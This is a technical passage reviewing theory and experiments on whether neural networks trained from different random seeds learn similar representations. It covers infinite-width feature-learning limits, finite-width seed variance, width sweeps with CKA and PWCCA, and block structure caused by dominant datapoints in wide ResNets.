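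Deeper networks need a more careful rule than averaging over neurons in every layer, which can leave a deep network stuck at its initial weights. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a later version of this approach still started at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, in networks with more than four layers.

Yang and Hu solved this problem with the maximal update parameterization. It keeps the usual random weights between hidden layers but shrinks the initial output weights by an additional factor of √N. For ordinary gradient descent, the learning rate is proportional to N in the first layer, independent of N in the middle layers and proportional to 1/N in the output layer. With one hidden layer, this parameterization is equivalent to the mean-field rule.

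They also classified the rules that scale the weights and learning rates by powers of the width N, excluding those for which the output blows up or never changes. Let the change in the last hidden layer's activations during training be proportional to N^(−r). If r is negative, the activations blow up as the network widens. If r is positive, the limit is kernel regression. Features change in the limit only when r is zero, and no rule gives both kernel regression and feature learning.

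Yang and Hu also proved that the features change in the infinite-width limit if and only if the feature kernel changes. Under any rule that learns features, training therefore cannot merely rotate the representation, because a rotation could change every neuron but would leave the geometry the same.

| | Lazy limit | Feature-learning limit |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each neuron | Shrinks to zero | Does not depend on width |
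| Feature kernel | Same for every seed, stays at its starting value | Same for every seed, changes with the data |
| Predictions on new inputs | Differ between seeds | Same for every seed |

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks of practical size have identical kernels and identically distributed neurons, as infinite-width theory predicts.

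The limit still depends on the distribution of the starting weights, the learning rates and the value of γ. The theory therefore predicts agreement between networks trained with the same recipe, but it does not imply that the data alone determine the features.

### Individual neurons in the limit

In both limits, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution. Kernels are averages over these neurons, so the kernels of two networks with different seeds can agree closely even if no neuron in one network has an exact match in the other.

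The difference can be large. Suppose each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of 100 uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and its weights point in a random direction. Then c² is 99.

| Neurons per layer | Kernel alignment between two seeds | Typical correlation of a neuron with its best match |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.45 |

CCA would give a perfect score at both widths, since each network's neurons span all 100 dimensions. Best matches improve slowly with width because a 100-dimensional space has a vast number of different directions. The bound that Entezari and colleagues proved for matching random neurons improves slowly with width for the same reason.

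Training could make neurons match much better if it moves them toward a few directions. In one small experiment, Chizat and colleagues trained a network of 20 neurons to imitate one with three. The neurons moved to the three correct directions when the initial weights were small, but when the weights were large, the network fitted the data while its neurons hardly moved. If networks trained from different seeds all end up with neurons in the same three directions, almost every neuron in one network will have a near-perfect counterpart in another.

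Even then, one-to-one matching would leave some neurons unmatched. If each of 900 neurons were equally likely to end up at any of the three directions, the number at each would typically vary by about 14 between seeds, and about 3% of the neurons would be unmatched. Li and colleagues suggested this kind of mismatch when they saw networks use different numbers of neurons for the same feature.

The feature-learning limit supports the claim that wide networks trained from different random initializations learn nearly the same feature kernels. Whether their individual neurons also match depends on how spread out the distribution of neurons is after training. The limit theorems don't determine this spread in general, because it depends on the task.

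### Seed differences at finite width

Real networks have finite width, so their kernels still vary with the seed during training. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated this variation for networks that learn features. To a first approximation, the variance between seeds is proportional to 1/N, where N is the width, both before and during training, but training can change the constant of proportionality. In the lazy limit the features are fixed, so the kernel's variance stays constant. When features change, differences in the kernel affect the network's errors, which then affect how the kernel changes.

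In their one-input example, this feedback makes seeds more alike. A network with tangent kernel K₀ before training has approximately

√(K₀² + 4γ²y²)

after it. With γ = y = 1, two seeds that start at 1.8 and 2.2 end at 2.69 and 2.97. Their difference falls from 20% of the average to 10%. A seed that starts with a small kernel learns more slowly, so its error lasts longer and increases its kernel by more. Bordelon and Pehlevan found a similar effect in an ensemble of 1,000 nonlinear networks with 256 neurons each, where the kernel's variance rose briefly and then fell.

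The pattern was more complicated in a four-layer linear network. The variance of the feature kernels built up from layer to layer, and stronger feature learning increased the differences between layers. However, the average kernel also grew, and the variance relative to its size was smaller with stronger feature learning. Feature learning therefore reduced c² in the earlier formula, so two networks would agree better at the same width.

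These are physics-style approximations, not rigorous proofs, and they work best when the network has many more neurons than training examples. With P examples and width N, the variance of the total training error is of order P/N, and the approximation breaks down when P is comparable to N. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) adds that in this range the feature kernels are best treated as random matrices, whose eigenvalues can be far from those of the infinite-width kernel. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, far more than the 3,584 filters in the widest layers of the sweep by Morcos and colleagues, so the theory does not predict the scores in that sweep, though it suggests why wide networks might agree.

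Finite width also shifts the average result across seeds. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that wider networks learned faster, even when outputs were averaged over eight seeds. At the same point in training, the outputs of wider networks varied more between seeds than those of narrow networks, but they varied less at the same training accuracy. A shift in the average kernel could also explain the difference between narrow and wide networks in the CKA sweep.

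Random variation in the kernel can also change the average error. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) studies networks with frozen random features and points out that predictions depend nonlinearly on the kernel. Two groups of networks with the same average kernel can therefore have different average errors.

### How long the agreement lasts

Yang and Hu's results assume a training time that doesn't increase with width. Longer training gives small differences between seeds more time to grow. The standard bound on the squared difference between the outputs of a finite network and its infinite-width limit is proportional to e^(Lt)/N, where t is training time, N is the number of neurons, and L is a constant that limits how fast differences can grow. This bound quickly becomes useless as training continues. With 100 times as many neurons, the same guarantee lasts only 4.6/L longer.

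Newer proofs give better bounds by comparing each neuron with a hypothetical copy that starts with the same weights but moves as it would in an infinitely wide network. Three main terms determine how fast the two separate. The first increases the separation when the neuron passes through a region where the loss curves downward. The second reduces it through the neuron's interactions with the others. The third continually adds error of order 1/√N because the finite network's output differs slightly from the infinite network's.

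In *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) proved that the average separation can stay proportional to 1/√N, with a factor that is polynomial rather than exponential in the training time and input dimension. If there are fewer than N training examples, the number of examples replaces N. The theorem requires that the target be another network with finitely many neurons, that the loss curve upward around each of those neurons, and that a small change to one neuron have little effect on the others. Because the theorem covers the neurons as well as the output, it also implies that the feature kernels of two seeds stay close.

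Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, removed the time limit for networks that learn quickly enough. If the excess loss of the infinitely wide network falls at least as fast as t^(−c), with c greater than 2, then the squared difference in outputs stays below a polynomial in the input dimension times N^(−min(1, c/6)), however long training lasts. Halving this bound takes four times as many neurons if c is 3, and twice as many if c is 6 or more.

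This result doesn't require the loss to curve upward near the solution, but it guarantees agreement only between outputs, not between hidden features. Both theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, and neither covers tasks where the loss falls too slowly or where small differences have a lasting effect on which features a network learns.

### The regime of the published width sweeps

Most practical networks use the standard parameterization, which makes the variance of each initial weight inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its neuron and gives all layers the same learning rate. Yang and Hu showed that very wide networks of this kind have stable outputs only if the learning rate falls as 1/N, and that at this rate the networks are lazy. In practice, researchers use much larger learning rates, and the networks learn features.

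Researchers disagree about why practical networks avoid the lazy limit. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) offers a plausible explanation, that their width is finite and their training steps are larger than the infinite-width analysis allows. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, tested two finite-width explanations and found neither sufficient. One was that weight changes align less well with activations than the theory assumes, but in transformers this alignment depended very little on width, even after about 2,000 batches.

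Haas and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the loss function. With squared error, a very large output produces a very large gradient, and training diverges. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which first converts the outputs into probabilities. This keeps the gradient with respect to each output from exceeding 1 in size, so the outputs can grow with width without disrupting training. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent, they proved that with a learning rate proportional to 1/√N, training is stable and the hidden features change by an amount that doesn't depend on width. The best learning rates in their experiments scaled with width in about this way, so a network 16 times as wide needed about a quarter of the learning rate, rather than a sixteenth.

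Morcos and colleagues trained networks of every width for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, at a learning rate of 0.001. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that gives every weight steps of roughly the same size regardless of its gradient, and batch normalization, which rescales each channel's activity and can prevent the activations from blowing up. The classification by Haas and colleagues does not cover this combination, so it does not establish which limit the networks were approaching as width increased. But with Adam, a wider layer receives more weight changes of the same size, and their combined effect on the next layer tends to be larger, so feature learning probably became stronger with width.

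The scores also show that these networks were not lazy, because the PWCCA distance between seeds fell during training. It would have stayed the same if the features had stayed at their starting values. The distance fell more in the widest networks than in the narrowest, whereas the lazy limit predicts that training should affect features less as networks get wider. The CKA sweep can't be used for this check because it lacks untrained networks at each width.

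Lazy training therefore cannot explain the agreement that Morcos and colleagues found. The feature-learning limit is a better candidate, but their comparison across widths does not isolate it, because feature learning probably grew stronger as the networks widened. Separating the effect of width from that of feature learning requires learning rates and initial weights that keep the strength of feature learning constant across widths.

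## Experiments that keep feature learning constant as width grows

Vyas and colleagues isolated the effect of width by using the maximal update parameterization, which keeps the change in hidden features about the same at every width. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-5M, a set of about five million generated images resembling those in CIFAR-10, and on about a million ImageNet photographs. They also trained transformers on Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and on C4, a large collection of web text. A transformer's width is how many numbers represent each piece of text inside the network. Most of the experiments used each example only once. The ImageNet experiments made several passes through the data, but the images were randomly altered, so the networks rarely trained on exactly the same picture twice.

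### Agreement between networks of different widths

Vyas and colleagues called a property consistent if its values stay within a small interval beyond some width. They checked that the difference between each width and the next kept shrinking, and that narrower networks steadily approached the widest one. The loss curves settled at these widths:

| Dataset | Network | Training | Width at which the loss settled |
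|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M | ResNet-18 | One pass | About 128 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Four passes with altered images | Near 512 |
| Wikitext-103 | Four-layer transformer | One pass | About 4,000 |

Practical networks often have widths in this range, and the language model GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. On C4, networks of different widths had the same loss early in training. Their losses then separated, but those of the wider networks stayed together for longer. Very narrow networks can behave qualitatively differently. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared GPT-style models with widths from 192 to 768 and found that the relationship between validation loss and learning rate was clearly different only at width 192.

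Two networks can have equal losses and still make errors on different inputs, so Vyas and colleagues also compared predictions on individual inputs. They recorded the output for the correct answer on held-out images and on hidden words in held-out text. As width increased, these outputs approached those of the widest network.

Inside the networks, they compared preactivations, the weighted sums that neurons compute before applying the nonlinearity. For a given image, the preactivations of all the neurons in a layer form a distribution, which was close to normal before training. Training on CIFAR-5M changed its shape substantially, but the new shape was nearly the same at every large width. This would be expected if neurons are draws from one distribution that training has altered. It is weak evidence about geometry, however, because two layers can have the same distribution for every image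 and still differ in which images they represent as similar.

The feature kernels are better evidence. After training, they looked alike across widths in every block of the ResNet, even in fine detail, and their CKA with the widest networks rose toward 1 as width grew. The transformers' kernels also converged.

These results depend on the parameterization. As a control, Vyas and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under the maximal update parameterization and under a parameterization that leads to the lazy limit, with the two set up to behave identically at width 128. Under the lazy parameterization, wider networks learned more slowly and performed worse. Transformers under the standard parameterization also did not approach a common behavior, and the widest failed to learn because the learning rate was too high for them. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning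 infinite limits of neural networks* includes a similar comparison, in which finite networks closely matched the infinite-width prediction only under the maximal update parameterization.

### Agreement between seeds

Vyas and colleagues averaged the kernels they displayed over several initializations, so most of the kernel evidence does not directly show that kernels from two seeds agree. They did the same in another experiment, which trained ResNets for 20 passes through CIFAR-10, and they pooled the neurons of eight networks to plot the ResNets' preactivations.

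Averaging removes much of the variation that comparing seeds is meant to measure. In the earlier formula for the alignment of untrained networks, 1/(1 + c²/N), averaging each kernel over eight seeds replaces c²/N with c²/(8N). With c² = 50 and 64 neurons, the alignment rises from 0.56 to 0.91. Agreement between averaged kernels therefore shows that the typical kernel stops depending on width, which is a separate prediction of the theory.

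The evidence on predictions is more direct. Vyas and colleagues found that the variance of the outputs across initializations falls as 1/N. Networks of different widths also start from different random weights, so when a single network's predictions approach those of the widest network, two initializations agree as well. However, the networks in each group saw the data in the same order, so these experiments leave out some of the randomness of an ordinary change of seed. This may matter little, since Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that, in small transformers that predict text one character at a time, changing the data order as well as the initialization increased disagreement by only about 4%.

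Vyas and colleagues also found that transformers' attention matrices converged as width increased. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text, and a head's attention matrix lists how much each position draws on every other. Vyas and colleagues made the heads larger but kept their number fixed. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) derived that all the heads in a layer become identical as head size goes to infinity in this way. In that paper's image transformers, the variance between heads fell roughly as the inverse square of head size. This makes the convergence less informative, since two wide transformers may have similar attention matrices partly because each has, in effect, only one head per layer.

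Increasing the number of heads instead keeps the heads diverse. According to Bordelon and colleagues, each head is then an independent draw from a distribution that training shapes, while the outputs and kernels of the layer as a whole become the same for every seed. They trained image transformers on CIFAR-5M from ten initializations, and the loss varied less between initializations as the number of heads grew. Early in training, the squared distance between a network's outputs and an estimate of the infinite limit was proportional to one over the number of heads, but later in training it shrank more slowly as heads were added. In language models trained on C4, the learned kernels of the largest models were very similar whether the extra size came from more heads or larger ones.

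### Why harder tasks and longer training need more width

In a network of finite width N, the average tangent kernel differs from its infinite-width value by an amount proportional to 1/N. This kernel sets the speed of learning, so a small difference can build up over time. Suppose a wide network's error on one part of the task decays as e^(−t), where t is training time, and a narrow network learns that part 2% more slowly. The narrow network's error is then 2% larger than the wide network's at t = 1 and about 10% larger at t = 5. The ratio of the two errors depends on t/N, so keeping it the same after ten times as much training takes about ten times the width.

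On an easy task this hardly matters, because by t = 5 less than 1% of the original error is left. Hard tasks have many parts that networks learn slowly, and the narrow network is always noticeably behind on some of them. This would explain why CIFAR-5M needed so much less width than Wikitext-103.

Vyas and colleagues examined why narrow networks learn more slowly. Each eigenvalue of the tangent kernel determines how fast the network learns the corresponding pattern over the inputs. In small lazy networks learning a quadratic function, the eigenvalues barely depended on width, but in narrower networks, more of the target function lay in the patterns with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn. The same was true of the final kernels of the CIFAR-5M ResNets, though the effect on learning speed was slight.

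Late in training, the loss on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 closely followed CN^(−β) + D, where N is the width and D is the estimated loss at infinite width. The exponent β differed between tasks and was far from 1, the value that expansions around the infinite-width limit predict. The limit may therefore describe what these networks approach as width grows, even when the expansions do not predict how quickly they approach it.

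### Variance across seeds and the bias of narrow width

Vyas and colleagues divided the extra loss of a finite network, compared with an infinitely wide one, into variance and bias. They trained several networks of the same width from different initializations and averaged their outputs. The variance is the amount by which averaging lowers the loss. The bias is the remaining gap between the loss of the averaged network and that of an infinitely wide network, which they approximated with the widest networks. For example, if a narrow network has a loss of 2.5, the average of many such networks has 2.4 and an infinitely wide network has 2.0, then the variance is 0.1 and the bias is 0.4.

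Averaging E networks with independent errors divides the variance by E. On ImageNet, most of the benefit came from the first three networks. Averaging does not reduce the bias, because all the networks share it.

At small widths the bias was much larger than the variance, and a single wide network outperformed an average of narrow ones. The gap was larger on harder tasks. Narrow networks therefore differ from wide ones mainly in a way that is shared across seeds. This fits the CKA sweep, in which networks were usually most similar to others of their own width.

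Accuracy and agreement between seeds can therefore improve for separate reasons as networks widen. Much of the accuracy gain comes from a change in what the average network computes, and this change would occur even if the variation between seeds stayed the same.

### Training repeatedly on the same data

The agreement weakened when networks trained many times on the same examples. Vyas and colleagues trained on a fixed subset of 200,000 CIFAR-5M images and measured the loss on those images. Neither the bias nor the variance went to zero, even at the largest widths they could test, although both became close to zero on new test images.

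The training losses were so small that Vyas and colleagues compared them on a logarithmic scale. On that scale 0.0001 looks very different from 0.001, so the disagreement on the training set could be tiny in absolute terms. But the networks also disagreed on test images in a harsher experiment that used 50,000 images, half of them with noisy labels. The networks overfitted, the variance between seeds was much larger, and some averages of narrow networks did better on the test set than averages of wider ones.

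ConvNeXt image classifiers trained on ImageNet had similar loss curves at every width for the first five passes through the data, or about 40,000 steps. The curves then diverged sharply as the networks overfitted.

These experiments compared losses, so they do not show how far the hidden layers diverged. ResNets trained for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 reached about 95% accuracy, and the averaged kernels of their final layers still agreed across widths. Repeating the data therefore does not by itself destroy the agreement, at least in the average kernel. The two published similarity sweeps also used CIFAR-10, and Morcos and colleagues trained their networks for 100 passes, well outside the conditions in which Vyas and colleagues found the clearest agreement. Large networks trained on small datasets can also develop block structure, which varies from seed to seed.

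### Aligning layers by rotation

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, compared individual trained networks without averaging their kernels. They used the standard parameterization and did not adjust the learning rate for width, so they did not hold feature learning constant. For each layer, they found the rotation that brought a network's activations closest to those of a much wider network and measured the remaining squared difference as a fraction of the wide network's activity. They computed the rotation on training images and the error on test images, so that overfitting would not make the match look better than it was.

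Their main experiments used scattering networks, which apply fixed filters within each channel and learn only how to combine channels. On CIFAR-10, across a 64-fold range of widths, the error fell with width in all seven hidden layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, it fell in most layers but stayed near 1 in the last few. For two representations with equal total activity, the error is 0 when they match perfectly and 2 when they are unrelated, so an error of 1 means partial agreement. The last layers might agree in an even wider network, but the experiment does not show this.

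Guth and colleagues also proved that rotation aligns random layers much more efficiently than reordering does. Suppose the variances along a layer's principal directions fall as m^(−α), where m is the direction's rank and α is greater than 1. After the best rotation, the squared error is at most a constant times N^(−η), with

η = (α − 1) / (2(2α − 1))

If α = 2, then η is 1/6, and halving the bound takes 64 times as many neurons. The bound still shrinks slowly, but its exponent does not depend on the number of inputs to the layer, as the exponent does in the bound Entezari and colleagues proved for reordering. In the trained networks α was close to 1, where the bound guarantees almost nothing, but the error fell anyway.

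To explain the agreement, Guth and colleagues proposed that each layer's neurons are random draws from a distribution that training has shaped. Because the draws differ, each network's representation is rotated differently, and the next layer's weights rotate to match. They tested this using the covariance of the weights, which describes the directions in which a layer's neurons vary most. In scattering networks with three hidden layers, the covariances of networks with different seeds converged after rotation as width increased. In a layer of 128 neurons, only about 30 directions mattered for accuracy.

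They then estimated the covariances from a trained network with seven hidden layers and drew new weights from normal distributions with those covariances. At the largest width, the new network classified 85% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, or 89% after they retrained its final layer, compared with 92% for the trained network. Most of what the trained network had learned was therefore in the distribution of its neurons, and the particular neurons could be replaced.

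In the same network, training mainly stretched the whole population of neurons along a few directions, and the neurons largely kept their initial positions relative to one another. Two seeds could therefore produce nearly the same geometry even though their individual neurons reflected different random initializations, but this may be specific to scattering networks. On ImageNet, normal distributions described the weights poorly at practical widths. Guth and colleagues connect this to reports that some neurons in ImageNet networks specialize in recognizable concepts, and such neurons could still recur across seeds.

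### Larger models and longer training

Vyas and colleagues compared networks after the same number of training steps, but developers usually train larger models for longer. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) let training time grow with model size. They used the maximal update parameterization to train transformers with widths from 768 to 2,048 on generated images and on records of chess games. They then subtracted an estimate of the lowest achievable loss from each loss curve and rescaled the curves to end at the same point.

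The rescaled curves were almost identical. When the learning rate decreased to zero, the differences between model sizes were smaller than the usual variation between seeds for much of training. In fully connected networks, the curves no longer matched when every width used the same learning rate instead of the maximal update parameterization. *Abra* (2026) reports a similar match in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

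The curves match partly because of the rescaling, which removes the difference in final loss between narrow and wide networks. Dividing each curve by its own final value also cancels some of the random variation between runs. The result shows that models of different sizes make the same relative progress, but Qiu and colleagues did not measure whether they make the same predictions or have the same hidden features.

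Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement between the predictions of models trained from different seeds by calculating how much the loss fell when they combined those predictions. They used three families of public language models, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, as well as their own character-level transformers. Disagreement decreased slowly with size in every family. With ten times as many parameters, it fell by about 27% in Pythia and 17% in the character-level models.

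The character-level models grow in depth as well as width, so their parameter count is proportional to the cube of the width, N. If disagreement fell as 1/N, ten times as many parameters would reduce it by 54%. Vyas and colleagues had already found that the loss departed from 1/N behavior late in training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not vary width alone or hold feature learning constant, so their results do not refute the 1/N prediction, but they are a reason to be wary of applying it to ordinary language models.

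The error that remained after combining models fell by about 32% for each tenfold increase in the size of the character-level models, faster than the disagreement fell. This remaining error resembles the bias of narrow width, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured it from an uncertain estimate of the lowest possible loss, not from the loss of an infinitely wide network. If the trend continues, differences between seeds will shrink in larger models but account for a growing share of the error.

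## Layers that differ from seed to seed in large networks

Large image classifiers trained on small datasets are an exception to the trend of wider networks learning more similar representations. When Nguyen and colleagues compared wide ResNets trained from different seeds, many consecutive later layers had very low CKA between networks. This did not happen in narrower networks of the same design. In each of the affected layers, a single direction carried most of the variance, and that direction differed from seed to seed.

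### Block structure

A ResNet is built from small groups of layers, and a residual connection adds each group's input to its output. Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images but 100 classes instead of ten. They increased the width from one to ten times normal in networks of 14 to 38 layers, and separately increased the depth from 32 to 164 layers at normal width. They trained each design from ten seeds for 300 passes through the data, then computed unbiased CKA between all pairs of layers and plotted the scores as heatmaps.

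Within a small network, the heatmap was a fine grid, because layers just after a residual connection resembled each other more than they resembled the layers in between. In wide or deep networks, a large bright square appeared, usually in the last two thirds of the network. It showed that many consecutive layers had nearly the same representation, a pattern that Nguyen and colleagues called block structure. Every seed of the wide and deep networks they checked had this structure, though its size and position varied. Wide networks developed it even without residual connections. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier seen something similar in a convolutional network made eight times as deep as usual. Its later layers all resembled the last one, and simple classifiers trained on them showed that these layers no longer improved the representation.

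A 38-layer ResNet of normal width had no block, and the heatmap comparing two seeds looked much like the heatmap comparing one network with itself. In wide and deep networks, layers outside the block still had some similarity across seeds, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. Networks of different widths and depths but similar accuracy showed the same pattern. Layers at the same relative depth matched when the networks had no block, but layers in a block did not resemble those of any other network.

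Wider networks can become more accurate even as some of their layers agree less from seed to seed. On CIFAR-10, the 38-layer ResNet averaged 93.8% accuracy at normal width and 95.7% at ten times that width. In the sweep by Morcos and colleagues, by contrast, agreement and accuracy rose together almost perfectly.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained the same designs on class-balanced subsets of the training set, still computing CKA on the full test set. With less data, narrower networks also developed a block. The block therefore results from a network being large relative to its training data, rather than from a particular number of neurons.

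Properties of the data other than the number of images may also matter. Among networks of normal width, the block appeared at greater depths on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although both datasets have 50,000 training images. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) studied a related pattern, in which the later layers of an image classifier, which they called the tunnel, resemble each other and add little to its accuracy. In four network designs, the tunnel was longer at normal width than at a quarter of it, but doubling the normal width did not lengthen it further. For VGG-19, training on several times as many images did not change the tunnel's length, while training on more classes shortened it. However, the tunnel and the block may have different causes. In the simpler networks, the tunnel kept about as many directions as there were classes, whereas a single direction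 dominates the layers of a block.

### How one direction can determine CKA

If the first principal component holds nearly all the variance in both layers, the terms for the other components in the CKA formula become negligible and

CKA ≈ ⟨p₁, q₁⟩²

where p₁ and q₁ are the first components of the two layers, scaled to length one.

Suppose two networks each have a layer with one large component and ten smaller ones that divide the remaining variance equally. The layers might share all ten smaller components but have unrelated large ones, or they might share only the large component.

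| Variance in the first component | CKA if only the ten smaller components match | CKA if only the first component matches |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.999 |

When the first component holds 90% of the variance, the similarity score can be near zero even if two networks agree in every other direction, or near one even if they agree in no other direction.

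Nguyen and colleagues found that the block layers were close to this extreme. The first principal component held a large share of the variance only in networks with a block. A heatmap of the squared cosines between the first components of different layers looked much like the CKA heatmap. When they removed the first component from every layer, the block almost disappeared, while the heatmaps of smaller networks hardly changed.

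The layers in a block still transformed their input nonlinearly, since their ReLUs switched off about as often as those elsewhere. But simple classifiers trained on successive layers improved little within the block, and deleting groups of layers from the middle third of the network had little effect on accuracy. Similar deletions reduced accuracy more in networks without a block.

### Dominant datapoints

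In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the large component to particular images. They measured how far each test image's activations extended along that component. In networks with a block, most images had small values, but a separate group, which they called dominant datapoints, had values that could be orders of magnitude above the median. The same images dominated throughout the block, which explains why its layers looked alike. Networks without a block had no such group, and the images with the largest values changed from layer to layer.

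A small group of images can produce most of a layer's variance because variance grows with the square of the activations. If one image in 100 has activations 30 times the usual size, all in the same direction, that direction accounts for about 90% of the variance. Unbiased CKA does not correct for this when several images share the direction.

The dominant images in a network looked alike, but what they had in common depended on the seed. In one 164-layer ResNet they had blue backgrounds, and in another with the same architecture they had white ones. To test whether color caused the large activations, Nguyen and colleagues made solid-colored images by repeating the top left pixel of a dominant image. In the first network, solid blue produced even larger activations than the original photographs, while solid white did not. The pattern was reversed in the second network, and green had little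 effect on either.

If different images dominate in two networks, their first components will be nearly unrelated. Suppose 10% of the images in each network dominate equally and the rest have values of zero. If the two groups of dominant images do not overlap, the squared cosine between the centered first components is about 0.01. If the groups share half their images, it is still only 0.20.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the explanation by leaving dominant images out of the test set. In three 164-layer networks trained from different seeds, removing the 10% of images with the largest values eliminated the block completely. Removing 1% was enough in one of the three networks.

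The color experiments and these three removals all used deep networks of normal width, so they are not direct evidence about width. The evidence from wide networks is more limited but consistent with these results. In a 38-layer ResNet at ten times normal width, removing the dominant images also eliminated the block. A 26-layer ResNet at eight times normal width, trained to detect cancer in tissue images, also had dominant datapoints.

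In a sample of 128 images, 14 were dominant in the wide network and only two in the deep one, a difference that matters for interpreting the scores. These counts come from one sample and one network of each kind, but they suggest that the dominant group in a wide network can be a substantial minority of the data rather than a few unusual images.

The block forms early in training. In a 110-layer network of normal width, the first component began to hold most of the variance after about 30 training steps. The heatmap changed little after the 20th of 300 passes through the data, but the dominant images kept changing until much later. The wide 38-layer network had a block by the tenth pass, but its representation was still quite different from the final one. Networks from different seeds already differed near the start of training, and Nguyen and colleagues attributed the differences to both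 the starting weights and the batches of images each network saw.

It is less clear why background colors become so prominent. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) suggests one possible reason. While a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the images whose losses changed most from step to step fell into small groups with strong, simple features, such as a bright blue sky.

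An untrained network already responds to sky, and because most images with sky show planes, using the sky to predict "plane" quickly reduces the loss. But this makes the network worse on other images with sky, such as those of birds. The two groups of images push the weights in opposite directions, and the sky feature can grow while their effects nearly cancel. Rosenfeld and Risteski found such groups in several architectures, though the particular groups varied. They did not examine block structure, and their account does not explain why only networks that are large relative to their training data develop it.

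### Training networks without the block

Nguyen and colleagues next tried to prevent the block from forming. They added a penalty to the training loss,

α max(v − 0.2, 0)

where v is the share of a layer's variance in its first component and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero until the first component holds more than 20% of the variance. They applied it to the ReLU layers in the last two thirds of the network, where blocks usually form.

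The penalty eliminated the block without reducing accuracy. The table gives the results for the 38-layer ResNet at ten times normal width.

| Training data | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| All of CIFAR-10 | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.5% | 81.1% |

In deep networks of normal width, accuracy also stayed the same or rose slightly, so a network does not need a dominant component to perform well. Nguyen and colleagues were cautious about attributing the small gains to the loss of the block, because the penalty might affect training in other ways.

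Several common training methods also weakened or eliminated the block. Shake-Shake regularization, which runs parallel branches of layers and mixes their outputs in random proportions during training, eliminated it in networks of every size tested. Transfer learning, in which a network starts from weights already trained on another task, reduced the block but did not remove it from the largest network. Randomly changing the colors of the training images also weakened it, as expected if background color was the cause. Training on batches of 16 images instead of 128 had the same effect, especially in deep networks.

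The penalty, transfer learning and Shake-Shake also made networks with different seeds more similar, visibly raising the CKA between corresponding layers that had been highly dissimilar after standard training.

### Different features or hidden agreement

The low scores could mean that large networks learn different things. The solid-color experiments support this, since two networks responded in opposite ways to the same blue and white images. The difference is not only one of scale. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a version of CKA that ignores the size of each image's activations, and it still separated dominant images from the rest because their activations pointed in a different direction. Rotating one such representation cannot make it match another.

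The networks might still share most of the features they use to classify images, with the dominant images masking this agreement in CKA scores. The dominant component seems to contribute little to accuracy, and networks became more alike when the penalty limited it. If their other directions had been unrelated, limiting the dominant component would not have produced much agreement.

The penalty experiment does not show how similar the networks' representations were without the penalty. In the earlier example, reducing the first component from 90% to 20% of the variance raises CKA from 0.001 to 0.62 without any change in the other features. Some of the increase in similarity across seeds could therefore come from revealing features that the networks already shared. But the penalty acts throughout training, so it could also have led the networks to learn more similar features. Both explanations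 are also possible for Shake-Shake. Transfer learning is even weaker evidence, because starting from the same pretrained weights is an obvious reason for the networks to be similar.

A more direct test would be to take ordinary networks from two seeds, remove the images that dominate in either one, and compute CKA between the networks on the remaining images. Nguyen and colleagues removed dominant images only when comparing layers within a single network. Their results therefore show that the seeds differ in one large, simple feature, but not how similar the rest of the representation is.

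### Conflict with the earlier width sweeps

Kornblith and colleagues found an apparently opposite result in their sweep, with CKA between seeds approaching 1 as networks became wider. The choice of estimator probably does not explain the conflict. Ordinary CKA drifts upward with width, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* demonstrates, but only when the variance is spread over many directions. In a layer with one dominant component, the effective number of directions is close to 1, and the chance level on 10,000 test images is about 0.0001. If the wide networks in that sweep had contained blocks with different dominant images, even ordinary CKA would have been low.

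The networks in the sweep by Morcos and colleagues therefore probably did not have such blocks. They had only eight convolutional layers, while the wide ResNets had 14 to 38 layers and residual connections. A large number of channels alone is evidently not enough to cause disagreement. The widest layers in the sweep had 3,584 filters, compared with 640 in the widest ResNets, and agreement still increased with width. But Morcos and colleagues examined only the last layer, so they could have missed a block earlier in the network.

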